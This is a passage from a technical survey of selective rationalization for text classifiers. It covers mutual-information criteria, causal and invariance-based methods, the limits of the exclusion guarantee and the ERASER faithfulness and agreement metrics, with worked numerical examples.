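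The transformer learns to classify from unaltered texts. To train the masks, the method makes two altered copies of each text for each correct label:

highlight copy = mask × text + (1 − mask) × blank

complement copy = (1 − mask) × text + mask × blank

"Text" stands for the words' embeddings and "blank" for an embedding that carries no information. The same transformer classifies both copies. Training adjusts the masks so that the transformer predicts the correct label from the highlight copy and gives that label a low probability on the complement copy. Because the masks change smoothly, backpropagation works without random sampling or estimated gradients.

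The method avoids interlocking because it never trains the transformer to classify the altered copies better. In the two-sentence example, the classifier would have trained on both sentences from the start, so a poor early mask couldn't make it worse at using the better sentence.

The masks also favor connected phrases by design. For each word i, the model outputs a strength wᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the word contributes

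wᵢ × e^(−d²/σᵢ)

to the mask of a word d places away. An S-shaped function turns the sum of all contributions into a mask value. With a strength of 2 and a spread of 4, a word adds 2 to its own total, 1.56 to each neighbor's and 0.74 to those two places away.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology, where the labels are ten hypotheses that a paper might address. They report state-of-the-art agreement with human highlights on both, as well as high faithfulness.

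They argue that such highlights explain the classification instead of determining it. But the label comes from the full text, so the user can no longer be sure that the unhighlighted words had no influence on it. The masks are also only as reliable as the transformer's output on partly blanked texts, which it was never trained to classify. These highlights therefore need the same tests of faithfulness as a post hoc explanation.

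## Words that predict the label without being the reason for it

A model can avoid both degeneration and interlocking and still highlight the wrong words. In the beer reviews, ratings for look and smell are correlated, so the ordinary training loss can reward the model for justifying a look rating with remarks on smell.

### What the training loss rewards

Researchers describe this loss in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A label that is equally likely to be positive or negative has an entropy of 1 bit. If a highlight makes one of the labels 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the highlight has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the label. In general,

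I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where Y is the label, Z is the highlight, H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y | Z) is the average entropy that remains once the highlight is known.

Models that predict labels rather than numerical ratings usually train on cross-entropy, which is low when the predictor gives the correct label a high probability. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, split it into two parts:

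cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + D(P(Y | Z) ‖ P(Ŷ | Z))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. A perfect predictor brings it to zero, leaving only H(Y | Z) in the loss. Since the selector can't change H(Y), minimizing the loss then means finding the highlight that has the most mutual information with the label. This is the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion.

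Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, give a toy example of how MMI goes wrong. Theirs concerns taste and smell, but the same numbers work for smell and look. Half of all beers come from a good brewery. Those beers get favorable remarks on smell 90% of the time and favorable remarks on look 90% of the time, while for other beers both figures are 10%. The look rating matches the remarks on look 90% of the time. If the remarks on smell are favorable, the brewery is good with a probability of 0.9, so the probability of favorable remarks on look is

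0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the probability of a positive look rating is

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

The remarks on smell therefore have 0.20 bits of mutual information with the look rating, compared with 0.53 for the remarks on look and none for irrelevant words. A perfect search would find the remarks on look, but a selector that starts with irrelevant words can lower its loss by moving to either kind of remark, so it may get stuck on the remarks on smell.

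The problem can be worse in real reviews than in the example. Someone who describes a beer's look in three neutral words and raves about its smell may still give it five stars for look, and the words about smell could then predict the look rating better than the words about look. The selector can also create misleading correlations, even in clean data, as Liu and colleagues showed in developing A2I.

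### The same prediction in every environment

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, assume that the training data come from several environments, such as different brands of beer. The real reason for a label should have the same relationship to it in every environment, while other correlations should shift. Their method, INVRAT, looks for the highlight with the most mutual information that also satisfies

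H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

where E is the environment. Once the highlight is known, knowing the environment must not help to predict the label.

Their toy example concerns a smell rating. In one environment, half the reviews have favorable remarks on smell. Those remarks, the overall verdict and the remarks on palate each predict the rating with 90% accuracy, so MMI has no basis for choosing between them. In another environment, 60% of reviews have favorable remarks on smell, and nothing else changes. A favorable remark on smell still means a positive rating 90% of the time. But a favorable overall verdict now means a positive rating 92.6% of the time, and an unfavorable one means a negative rating 86.7% of the time. For palate, the figures become 91.2% and 88.3%. Only the remarks on smell keep the same relationship to the rating in both environments, as the condition requires.

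To enforce it, INVRAT trains two predictors on the same highlights and gives one of them the environment as well. The selector minimizes

Lᵢ + λ × h(Lᵢ − Lₑ)

where Lₑ is the loss of the predictor that receives the environment, Lᵢ is the loss of the other one, and h is an increasing function. If the highlight contains the overall verdict, knowing the environment gives one predictor an advantage, which adds to the selector's loss. In the toy example, though, this advantage is only about 0.002 bits. Unlimited data would reveal it, but a training set of ordinary size might not, so in practice the environments need to differ much more.

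Chang and colleagues tested INVRAT on film reviews after adding a comma or a full stop to each one. The mark matched the label in 90% of reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other, but in only 10% to 30% of test reviews. The ordinary model labeled 72% of test reviews correctly and highlighted the added mark in 78% of them. INVRAT labeled 87% correctly and never highlighted the mark. The complement predictor described earlier would not help here, because it penalizes the selector for leaving any predictive mark outside the highlight.

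On beer reviews with 20-word highlights, INVRAT raised F1 from 12.3 to 53.5 for look, from 34.3 to 42.6 for smell and from 21.6 to 48.0 for palate. Label accuracy barely reflected the difference in F1. For look, the model with the complement predictor labeled 82.6% of validation reviews correctly with an F1 of 14.5, while INVRAT labeled 81.3% correctly.

INVRAT needs training data divided into environments so that the misleading correlations change between them and the real relationship does not. For the beer reviews, the researchers used the same kind of formula as Lei and colleagues, which predicts one rating from the others. The quarter of reviews with the smallest errors became one environment, and the next quarter became the other. Most datasets have no such extra ratings. The method also accepts a misleading correlation that is equally strong in every environment, and it rejects a real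 reason if, say, one brand's fans rate more generously than another's. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that it is nearly impossible to find a division that exposes every misleading feature. The method is easier to apply when the likely bias is known in advance. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) uses INVRAT's invariance condition to detect toxic language.

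### A separate case for each label

MMI also produces only one highlight, even when a text contains arguments for both labels. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) presented an earlier method, CAR, designed to produce one highlight per label.

For the label "positive", CAR trains one selector on positive reviews and another on negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, estimates whether a highlight came from a positive review. Training rewards both selectors for highlights that the discriminator attributes to positive reviews. If "delicious" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the selector for negative reviews can rarely pick it, so the word remains a good sign of a positive review. Full stops appear in nearly all reviews of both kinds, so both selectors can pick them equally often. They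 therefore don't help the discriminator and can't serve as a code for the label. The researchers proved that the best strategy is to pick words that are more common under the label in question, but the proof covers only texts whose words occur independently of each other. A matching set of networks handles the label "negative".

For one beer with a positive look rating, CAR highlighted "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for the rating and "really light body like water" as evidence against it, though the second phrase describes the beer's body, not its look.

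CAR helps most when a text contains evidence for both labels. On Amazon reviews that list pros and cons, its highlights for the correct label had an F1 of 43.6 for books and 46.4 for electronics, compared with 29.5 and 31.3 for the ordinary model. It did worse than the ordinary model on reviews of beer's smell, with an F1 of 40.1 versus 57.3. Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotated passages there often mix praise and complaint, while each CAR highlight covers only one side. Hotel reviews tend to be short and clear about cleanliness, so they contain little evidence for the opposing label, and CAR often highlighted remarks about something else to support it.

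CAR doesn't solve the problem of correlated words. Favorable remarks on smell are more common in reviews with a positive look rating, so they count as evidence for that rating under CAR too.

### Criteria taken from causal graphs

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a court case in which a man punched another in a fight over a trivial matter. The victim fell, hit his head and died, although the attacker had tried to resuscitate him. The charge was manslaughter, but a model could easily predict intentional homicide, because that charge is more common and its case descriptions also mention violence and death.

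Yue and colleagues attribute such errors to a confounder, a background factor that influences both the text and the choice of highlight. Their method, Inter_RAT, corrects for it with a standard formula from causal inference:

P(R | do(X)) = Σ P(R | X, c) × P(c), summed over every value c of the confounder

Here X is the text and R is the highlight. An ordinary selector in effect weights each c by its probability given the text, whereas the formula weights it by its overall probability. Suppose the selector would highlight "resuscitated" with probability 0.1 in a homicide case and 0.8 in a manslaughter case. If the violent words in the text make homicide 95% likely, an ordinary selector highlights "resuscitated" with probability 0.135. If 70% of all cases are homicides, the formula raises that probability to 0.31.

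The formula requires the confounder to be known, and it usually isn't. Yue and colleagues use the set of labels as a partial substitute. That makes sense for criminal charges, but in the beer example the confounder is the brewery, which the labels don't identify. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* instead selects words by their probability of having caused the label. It assesses each word separately, and Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) say in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* that this is feasible only for very short texts.

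The *D-Separation* paper needs neither environments nor a known confounder. In the beer example, once the remarks on look are known, the remarks on smell add nothing to the prediction of the look rating. In the language of causal graphs, the remarks on look d-separate the other two, meaning that they block every path between them. Liu and colleagues proved that a highlight contains all the direct causes of the label exactly when it d-separates the label from the remaining words, provided that the label doesn't influence the text. Their criterion, minimum conditional dependence (MCD), therefore minimizes

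D(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z))

With perfect predictors, MCD and MMI would rank every selector in the same order. Averaged over all texts, the divergence that MCD minimizes equals H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X), and H(Y | X) doesn't depend on the selection.

Any advantage must therefore come from training. MCD trains its predictor on full texts as well as highlights, and the selector learns to make the two outputs agree. Because the predictor must also handle full texts, it is less able to learn a code. In the test where pretraining taught the selector to signal the label with about 75% accuracy, MCD had an F1 of 63.1 for palate, 12 points above FR.

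The 2024 paper does change the ranking, by considering only the words left behind. Its criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), maximizes

D(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X without Z))

The table applies MMI and MRD to the toy example about look, in bits.

| Selected words | Mutual information | Remaining discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks on look | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Remarks on smell | 0.20 | 0 |
| Irrelevant words | 0 | 0 |

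Removing the remarks on smell changes nothing as long as the remarks on look remain, so a selector gains nothing by moving from irrelevant words to smell. Liu and colleagues argue that adding a penalty to MMI, as INVRAT does, can't reliably achieve this. If the penalty is too weak, smell still scores better than irrelevant words. If it is too strong, irrelevant words can compete with the real reason.

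MRD has the opposite weakness with repeated evidence. The diner's review from earlier praises the food twice, so removing either statement alone barely changes the prediction, and neither scores well until the selector picks both. MRD's assumption that the label doesn't influence the text is also questionable. Invariant rationalization instead assumes that the overall verdict is partly a result of the smell rating. If so, removing the verdict would change the prediction even if the remarks on smell remained, and MRD would reward selecting it. In the beer data, the same person wrote the review and gave the ratings, so neither assumption is obviously right.

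The next table gives F1 on the original beer reviews, in which the ratings are strongly correlated, with about 10% of the words selected.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, reported by Yue and colleagues | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Ordinary model, reported in the MRD paper | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Inter_RAT | 54.6 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
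| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

The two rows for the ordinary model differ by as much as 36 points. With the better results, the ordinary model beats INVRAT on all three aspects and Inter_RAT on two, so much of the apparent benefit of those methods may come from weak baselines. MCD and MRD still score higher, but MCD's lead on palate is under one point. On smell, the ordinary model's five runs had a standard deviation of 21.7, which suggests that at least one run failed and lowered the average.

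### Finding the rest of the evidence

The diner's review comes from *Breaking Free from MMI*, in which Liu and colleagues trace incomplete highlights partly to the way mutual information adds up. For two pieces of evidence, R₁ and R₂,

I(Y; R₁, R₂) = I(Y; R₁) + I(Y; R₂ | R₁)

The last term is what R₂ adds once R₁ is known. It is small when the two pieces repeat each other, as in the diner's review. It isn't always small, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. For example, "not" and "good" can reveal more together than the sum of what they reveal separately.

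To check how common the problem is, the researchers took the words that people had annotated in beer reviews, replaced some of them with random words from the same review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. Once more than about 60% of the words were annotated ones, adding more of them improved the loss and accuracy more slowly.

They propose training the selector to maximize the norm of the highlight's representation instead. The representation is the list of numbers the predictor's network computes from the highlight, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A trained network responds strongly to some directions in its input and hardly at all to others. For example, a layer that passes on only the first of two numbers turns (3, 1) into 3 and (1, 3) into 1, although both inputs have the same norm. A large output norm therefore suggests that the network has learned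 to use the input. In the replacement experiment, the norm grew faster as the share of genuine words rose.

The predictor still trains on cross-entropy. The table shows average F1 over five runs with about 15% of the words selected.

| Reviews | MMI | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, smell | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotels, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

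The combination did best on all four, so these results favor supplementing MMI over abandoning it. Liu and colleagues explain that MMI gives a stronger gradient early in training and the norm gives a stronger one later. But the norm doesn't distinguish reasons from words that are merely correlated with the label. If the predictor has learned to use remarks on smell to predict look, those remarks will also produce a large norm.

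*Exploring Practical Gaps* (2025) traces a problem much like interlocking to the way models estimate mutual information. The selector's loss is H(Y | Z), the entropy of the label given the highlight, plus the predictor's error, and the selector has no access to the entropy alone. Suppose the current highlight has an entropy of 0.40 and a predictor error of 0.02, while a better highlight has an entropy of 0.30 but an error of 0.20 because the predictor has rarely received it. The loss is 0.42 for the current highlight and 0.50 for the better one, so the selector keeps the current highlight.

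Liu and colleagues found that selectors settle into a narrow range of highlights. After about 100 passes through the beer reviews, a typical highlight changed by only about two words from one update to the next. To expose the predictor to more alternatives, they make small random changes to the selected words, so that it also learns from similar highlights. Completely random selections would add more variety, but too few of the words would be informative. The small changes improved agreement with human highlights by up to 6.6% across six datasets.

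### Whether a correlated word is a wrong explanation

If a model predicts a beer's look from remarks on its smell, highlighting those remarks is faithful and shows the user that the model relied on the wrong evidence, as highlighting "Posting" did for the newsgroup classifier. Chang and colleagues concede that MMI highlights "may still be faithfully reporting the model's behavior". Their aim, like that of the causal methods, is to find what explains the label in the data, not what explains a particular model's output.

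In a select-then-predict model, better highlights can also mean more accurate predictions. On the altered film reviews, INVRAT was 15 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary model because its predictor did not rely on the added punctuation. The ordinary model highlighted that punctuation in 78% of the test reviews.

A method can also improve the highlights without correcting the model. MRD trains its predictor on full texts and on texts with the highlighted words removed, but never on the highlighted words alone. If that predictor labels the full text, it can still use remarks on smell to judge a beer's look, even when the highlight shows only remarks on look. The user would then see a more plausible explanation, with no sign that the model had relied on smell.

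## What is proved when the predictor sees only the highlight

A predictor trained on full texts can rely on words that the highlight leaves out. Lei and colleagues prevent this by passing only the highlighted words to the predictor. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this advantage "certification of exclusion" and says that unselected input is guaranteed not to contribute to the prediction. That is true of the predictor but not of the whole model, because the selector reads every word.

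### What the guarantee covers

If x is the text, s(x) the mask and f the predictor, the model's output is

f(s(x) × x)

where multiplying by the mask keeps the selected words and blanks out the others. If two texts lead to the same masked text, the predictor gives both the same output, whatever the rest of each text contains. This follows from the design, so nobody has to test it, and it holds however complicated the predictor is. But changing an unselected word can change s(x), and the output can change with it. An unselected word can therefore reverse the label without ever reaching the predictor.

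Even the narrow guarantee fails if the predictor receives embeddings computed from the full text. Jain and colleagues point out that in a transformer or a bidirectional recurrent network, the embedding of one word may contain information from any other word. Suppose a reviewer writes that a beer's head "was not thick" and the selector picks only "thick". If the model blanks out the other words before computing embeddings, the predictor has no access to "not". If it computes the embeddings first, the one for "thick" may reflect the negation. The user sees the same highlight either way. FRESH avoids this problem because its second classifier starts from the shortened text.

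### A verdict before the selection

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a "dominant selector", which can control the output without a code like the first-word signal. Their invented example is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly labels it negative and highlights "disappointed". In this example, "Iran" is the stronger sign of a negative label in the training data, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the output positive. But the selector was trained on human highlights, and people avoid giving the mention of a country as their reason. It therefore chooses the negative label because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

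The predictor can become more accurate by treating the highlight as a sign of how the selector classified the review. Suppose only 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, because many people write "not disappointed". If the selector highlights the word only after classifying a review as negative, and those classifications are right 90% of the time, then 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives the word are negative. The predictor therefore learns to treat "disappointed" as strong evidence of a negative review, although the word alone is weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "predict-select-predict" chain, in which the final prediction only repeats the selector's decision.

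In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) measured how accurate such a hidden decision can be. The task was to label a claim as supported or refuted by an accompanying Wikipedia text. A classifier needs the claim to do this well. BERT labeled 92% of test cases correctly when given both the claim and the text, but only 56% when trained on the text alone. Holvoet then trained the select-then-predict model of Paranjape and colleagues with an extra penalty for every word it selected from the claim. The best models highlighted nothing from the claim and still labeled 80% of test cases correctly when they selected a tenth of the input, and 78% when they selected a fifth.

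In these tests, the predictor never received the claim, so the exclusion guarantee held, but the labels clearly depended on the claim. The selector must have conveyed information about the claim through its choice of other words. When Holvoet gave the same highlights to a classifier trained on full inputs, the classifier was right on only 49% of validation examples. It had never trained on fragments, which may have lowered its score.

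The penalty pushed the models towards this behavior, but the behavior also appeared without it. In ordinary training runs with different random seeds, models highlighted from 2% to 94% of the claim. Some that highlighted only 2% to 4% still labeled 75% to 77% of test cases correctly. A developer could therefore get such a model by chance and see nothing unusual in its accuracy.

### Dispute, debugging and advice

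Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses for a highlight, and the film review causes trouble for all of them.

A user who disputes the label might complain that the model ignored "interesting". The highlight can't support this, because the selector read that word and may have used it. A complaint that the highlighted words don't justify the label has a firmer basis, since the predictor computed the label from those words. But that complaint would be about "disappointed", and correcting how the predictor treats that word would leave the selector's bias against "Iran" in place.

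A developer debugging the model may want to know whether it used the wrong words or misjudged the right ones. Here the highlight suggests that the predictor treated a mild complaint about length as a verdict on the film. The developer might then add favorable reviews containing "disappointed" to the training data, although the error began with another word.

Someone who doesn't know the right label and wants advice may trust the model more if it highlights sensible words. They would expect a word like "disappointed", so highlighting it would increase their trust in a biased model. A meaningless highlight, such as a full stop, would at least make them cautious.

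The same difficulty arises when the label is reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that label a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights passages that summarize the review. If the maker claims that the book holder's sturdiness didn't affect the label, the highlight "nice" can't show whether this is true, because the selector may have chosen that word after reading about the sturdiness. The claim seems easier to check against the summary, but only if the selector was in fact summarizing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this would require a selector with no access to the labeling task, and that no model at the time had one.

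### The word that decides which words matter

Like the troponin level in the medical example, a word can determine which other words matter and still be missing from the highlight. Suppose business travelers rate hotels only on the wifi and families only on the pool. Given the review "Here on business. Lovely pool. The wifi kept dropping.", the selector reads "business" and highlights "The wifi kept dropping", and the predictor labels the review negative. If the guest had written "Here with the children" instead, the selector would have highlighted "Lovely pool" and the label would have been positive, although neither highlight includes the words that changed the label.

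Jethani and colleagues proved in their Lemma 2 that joint training favors such omissions when the label comes from a decision tree and the penalty grows with the number of selected features. In the tree, some features determine which branch applies, and each branch ends in a different set of features that determines the label. The best solution leaves out every feature that serves only to choose a branch.

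The proof compares two selectors. One highlights all the features along the relevant branch, including "business" in the hotel example. The other highlights only the set at the end. Because each branch ends in a different set, the predictor can tell from the selection which branch applies, so both selectors lead to equally good predictions. If T is the full set, S the smaller one and R the penalty, the selector that omits "business" is better by

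λ × average of [R(size of T) − R(size of S)]

which is positive whenever the tree has a feature that only chooses a branch. The lemma doesn't cover cases where two branches use the same words. "Quiet" might be praise from a family and a complaint from a group looking for nightlife, so receiving that word alone would not tell the predictor which kind of guest wrote the review. The selector would then have to highlight the kind of guest or signal it in some other way.

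In one test on artificial data, the sign of one number determined which of the other numbers the label depended on. INVASE, a jointly trained method, selected that number in only 41% of examples but labeled 71.3% of all examples correctly. REAL-X always selected it and labeled 70.1% correctly, so accuracy did not reveal INVASE's omission. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

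### Highlights that change with a synonym

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that a highlight explains nothing unless people understand how the selector chose it. In their example, an ordinary classifier reads the full text. A selector picks the first word if that classifier's output is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a second classifier learns to recover the output from the selection. The combined model is about as accurate as the original opaque classifier and no easier to understand.

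They then make the trick harder to spot by having the selector pick the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the hidden classifier's output. These highlights would look reasonable to a reader. Finally, they point out that a single network could learn to imitate both the hidden classifier and the selection rule, which would leave a standard selector and predictor with no visible extra part. A complement predictor would not help, since it doesn't keep such signals out of the highlight.

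Zheng and colleagues compare a highlight to the embedding that an image classifier computes just before its final step. The embedding also condenses the input, and similar images often have similar embeddings, but researchers rarely treat it as an explanation because they don't understand the network that produced it. Unlike an embedding, a highlight is readable, which makes it more useful for checking the predictor but also makes a misleading highlight more convincing.

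The researchers trained two models to assign one of five labels to single sentences from film reviews. One used the design of Lei and colleagues, and the other used HardKuma, the stretched and clipped mask of Bastings and colleagues. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". BERT proposed 30 replacements that fitted the sentence, and the researchers filtered these with a dictionary of synonyms. Five graduate students checked 100 of the altered sentences and judged that 91 kept the same sentiment and that the original highlight was still adequate in all 91.

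The table covers only replacements that left the model's label unchanged.

| | Lei et al. | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on test sentences | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| Words selected | 23.1% | 24.9% |
| Replacements that changed the highlight | 22.6% | 33.5% |
| Changes in selection that occurred at the replaced word | 78.3% | 29.6% |

HardKuma was more accurate but less stable. Over 70% of the changes to its highlights affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Most altered highlights gained or lost only one word. Part of the difference between the models may come from how the researchers counted, since a HardKuma word counts as selected even if its mask value is barely above zero.

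To test whether people could predict these changes, Zheng and colleagues showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten pairs of original and altered sentences with the model's highlights. The students then answered 20 questions, each asking them to pick the real pair of highlights from two options. They got 45 of 80 answers right, where guessing would give about 40. With so few answers, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 67%, so some students may have understood a little. They also had only ten examples to learn from.

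These experiments show that the selectors are hard to predict, not that they make hidden decisions. If two words are each enough for the label, a selector might switch between them without misleading anyone. Zheng and colleagues also report no comparison with post hoc explanations, which might change just as often. Holvoet's results are better evidence of hidden decisions, and the word replacements show how hard it would be for a user to notice such decisions.

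### What exclusion is still good for

The guarantee still has an advantage over attention weights. A word with a low attention weight can have a large effect on the output, and very different sets of weights can lead to the same output. With a select-then-predict model, a developer who finds a bad label can at least run the predictor on the highlighted words and reproduce the last step exactly.

The guarantee is less useful for showing that a model has ignored something. Jain and colleagues cite a model's possible use of gender as a reason to want faithful explanations. If a highlight contains no gendered words, the predictor didn't receive any, but the selector may have used them to choose the highlight. To rule that out, a developer would have to remove those words before the selector reads the text.

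Liu and colleagues offer a different defense in their paper on A2I. They say the method explains the connection between a text and its label in the data, not the output of a particular model. They repeat this in *Breaking Free from MMI* and suggest using highlights to clean training data. A small model could remove irrelevant or harmful material from texts before developers train a larger model on them.

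On this view, a highlight can be useful even if nobody understands the selector, because researchers can judge it against the data. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know why a model labeled their text as it did. It also fits poorly with the exclusion guarantee, which both papers list as an advantage of the method, because that guarantee is about one particular predictor.

A hidden decision can also distort the picture of the data. In the film example, 90% of the reviews in which the selector highlights "disappointed" are negative, compared with 60% of all the reviews that contain the word. A new classifier trained on the "cleaned" reviews would learn that the word is a much stronger sign of a negative label than it is in the original reviews. Liu and colleagues take Zheng and colleagues' work as evidence that degeneration is more complex than researchers had thought, and see this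 kind of distortion as one source of the problem. A2I's attacker is designed to correct the distortion during training, but it doesn't make the selector's choices understandable.

### Predicting first

Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the early decision openly. In their predict-select-verify method, the predictor labels the full text, a selector picks some words, and the program checks that the predictor gives those words alone the same label. The user can treat the highlight as evidence for a label the model has already chosen. The method also avoids losing accuracy by discarding text. In results that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, select-then-predict models usually made more errors than full-text classifiers, in one case about three times as many.

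This gives up the exclusion guarantee, since every word can influence the label. The check also doesn't ensure that the highlight shows the main reason. The predictor could label the film review negative because of "Iran", and the highlight "disappointed" would still pass if that word alone also led to a negative label. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the highlight needn't include all the evidence the predictor used, and that a single word such as "nice" could pass while telling the user very little.

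Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a comparison with another label. The user picks words that they think support the other label. If the predictor chooses that label when given only those words, the program searches for the smallest addition that restores the original one. For example, a BERT classifier labeled a news article about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology, although the correct label was business. Given only the body of the article, it chose business. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title was enough to change the label back. A developer can see from this which words made the difference between the two labels. In the film review, a user who started from "Interesting movie" might discover the effect of "Iran" this way. Jacovi and Goldberg present such examples but no test of whether the comparisons help users.

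Zheng and colleagues object that the method runs the predictor on texts with missing words, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by also training the predictor on randomly highlighted texts, but these may still differ from the highlights it receives later. Zheng and colleagues would rather have the model produce the highlight before the prediction, provided people can understand how the selector works.

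### Concepts between the highlight and the label

*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLARITY, a model that turns the highlight into a list of concept scores between 0 and 1, then uses a classifier to compute the label from those scores. A user could in principle set one score to zero and see whether the label changes. Computing concept scores first reduces accuracy only slightly. With a small version of BERT, CLARITY labeled 90.6% of news articles and 96.0% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 91.0% and 96.2% for a standard BERT classifier.

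However, the part that computes the concepts also receives the encoder's embeddings of the text. If these come from the full text, as the paper's equations suggest, they can carry information from unselected words. An optional shortcut also passes the encoder's output directly to the classifier. Bailleux and colleagues examined cases where the highlight alone didn't preserve the model's label, and attributed 42% of them to cues missing from the highlight.

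The concepts are also hard to interpret. Training includes no human descriptions of them, so the researchers refer to them by number. In their analysis, the ten most active concepts were always active together, in the same 20 texts. Concept 12 had almost the same score for food, service, ambiance and noise in restaurant reviews. In four of five texts, changing any one of the top concepts barely affected the output. Bailleux and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts may work as a group, which makes each one less meaningful. The group could simply be passing on a decision the model has already made.

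### Full context with restricted learning

*Enhancing Model Explainability and Performance via Attention-guided Gradient Restriction* (2026) presents GLASS, which computes the output from the whole text. An extractor, trained on a small set of human highlights, identifies influential words, and during training the gradient passes only through those words. At assigning medical codes, GLASS was more accurate than a model trained normally on full texts and scored higher on measures of faithfulness.

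The exclusion guarantee doesn't apply to GLASS, because every word takes part in computing the output. GLASS restricts only how the model learns, by preventing errors from adjusting the network through the unselected words. Even this restriction may be incomplete. If the selected words' embeddings already contain information from their neighbors, the gradient depends on those neighbors too. And if the network processes all words with the same parameters, as transformers do, what it learns from the selected words also changes how it handles the rest. A doctor who sees a highlighted phrase beside a medical code therefore can't conclude that the rest of the patient's record had no effect on the code.

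## Measuring whether a highlight is faithful

When a model computes its label from the whole text, a developer can check whether the highlighted words mattered by deleting words and running the model again. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues turned this check into two scores:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the text, r is the highlight, j is the label the model chose for the full text, and m( )ⱼ is the probability the model gives that label. A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the model loses confidence without the highlighted words, and a low sufficiency score, meaning the model is about as confident with the highlight alone as with the full text.

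Suppose a review reads "The plot drags and half the jokes fall flat, but the acting is wonderful", and a classifier gives it a 0.70 probability of being positive. The other probabilities in the table are also invented.

| Highlight | Highlight alone | Text without it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the acting is wonderful" | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| "The plot drags" | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.60 |

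The sufficiency score is negative because the model is more confident with the highlight alone than with the full text, where the complaints counted against the label. ERASER treats lower scores as better, but a score of −0.25 also means that the highlight omits text that affected the output. In the second row, comprehensiveness is negative because deleting a complaint makes the model more confident that the review is positive.

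### The data and the cut

ERASER combines seven datasets in which people had highlighted their evidence. The last column shows how closely people agreed on which words to highlight, as an F1 score. DeYoung and colleagues did not measure this agreement for the medical trials.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | – |
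| BoolQ | Answering a yes-or-no question from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice questions about common sense | 28 | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.80 |

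Many methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting words outright. To turn these scores into a highlight, the researchers keep the top-scoring words, as many as people highlighted on average in that dataset. They also use a version without a single cutoff, which averages the results from highlighting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

The score depends on what shares of the words are deleted. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which tests large language models after removing some of their attention layers, uses shares from 10% to 50%. These average 30%, compared with 17% in ERASER, so scores from the two are not comparable.

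A score also means little without a random highlight to compare it with. On FEVER, highlights from attention weights had a sufficiency score of 0.122, the same as randomly chosen words.

### Overlap with human highlights

ERASER separately measures how well a method's highlights agree with people's, in three ways. Token F1 compares the two sets of highlighted words directly. A looser measure counts a highlighted passage as correct if the words it shares with a human-highlighted passage make up more than half of all the words in either. For example, two four-word passages that share three words cover five words in total, so the match counts. The third measure uses the method's ranking of all the words and gives a higher score when the human-highlighted ones are near the top.

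These measures can move in opposite directions. When DeYoung and colleagues added human highlights to the Lei model's training on film reviews, its score for matching passages rose from 0.012 to 0.124, but its token F1 fell from 0.322 to 0.285.

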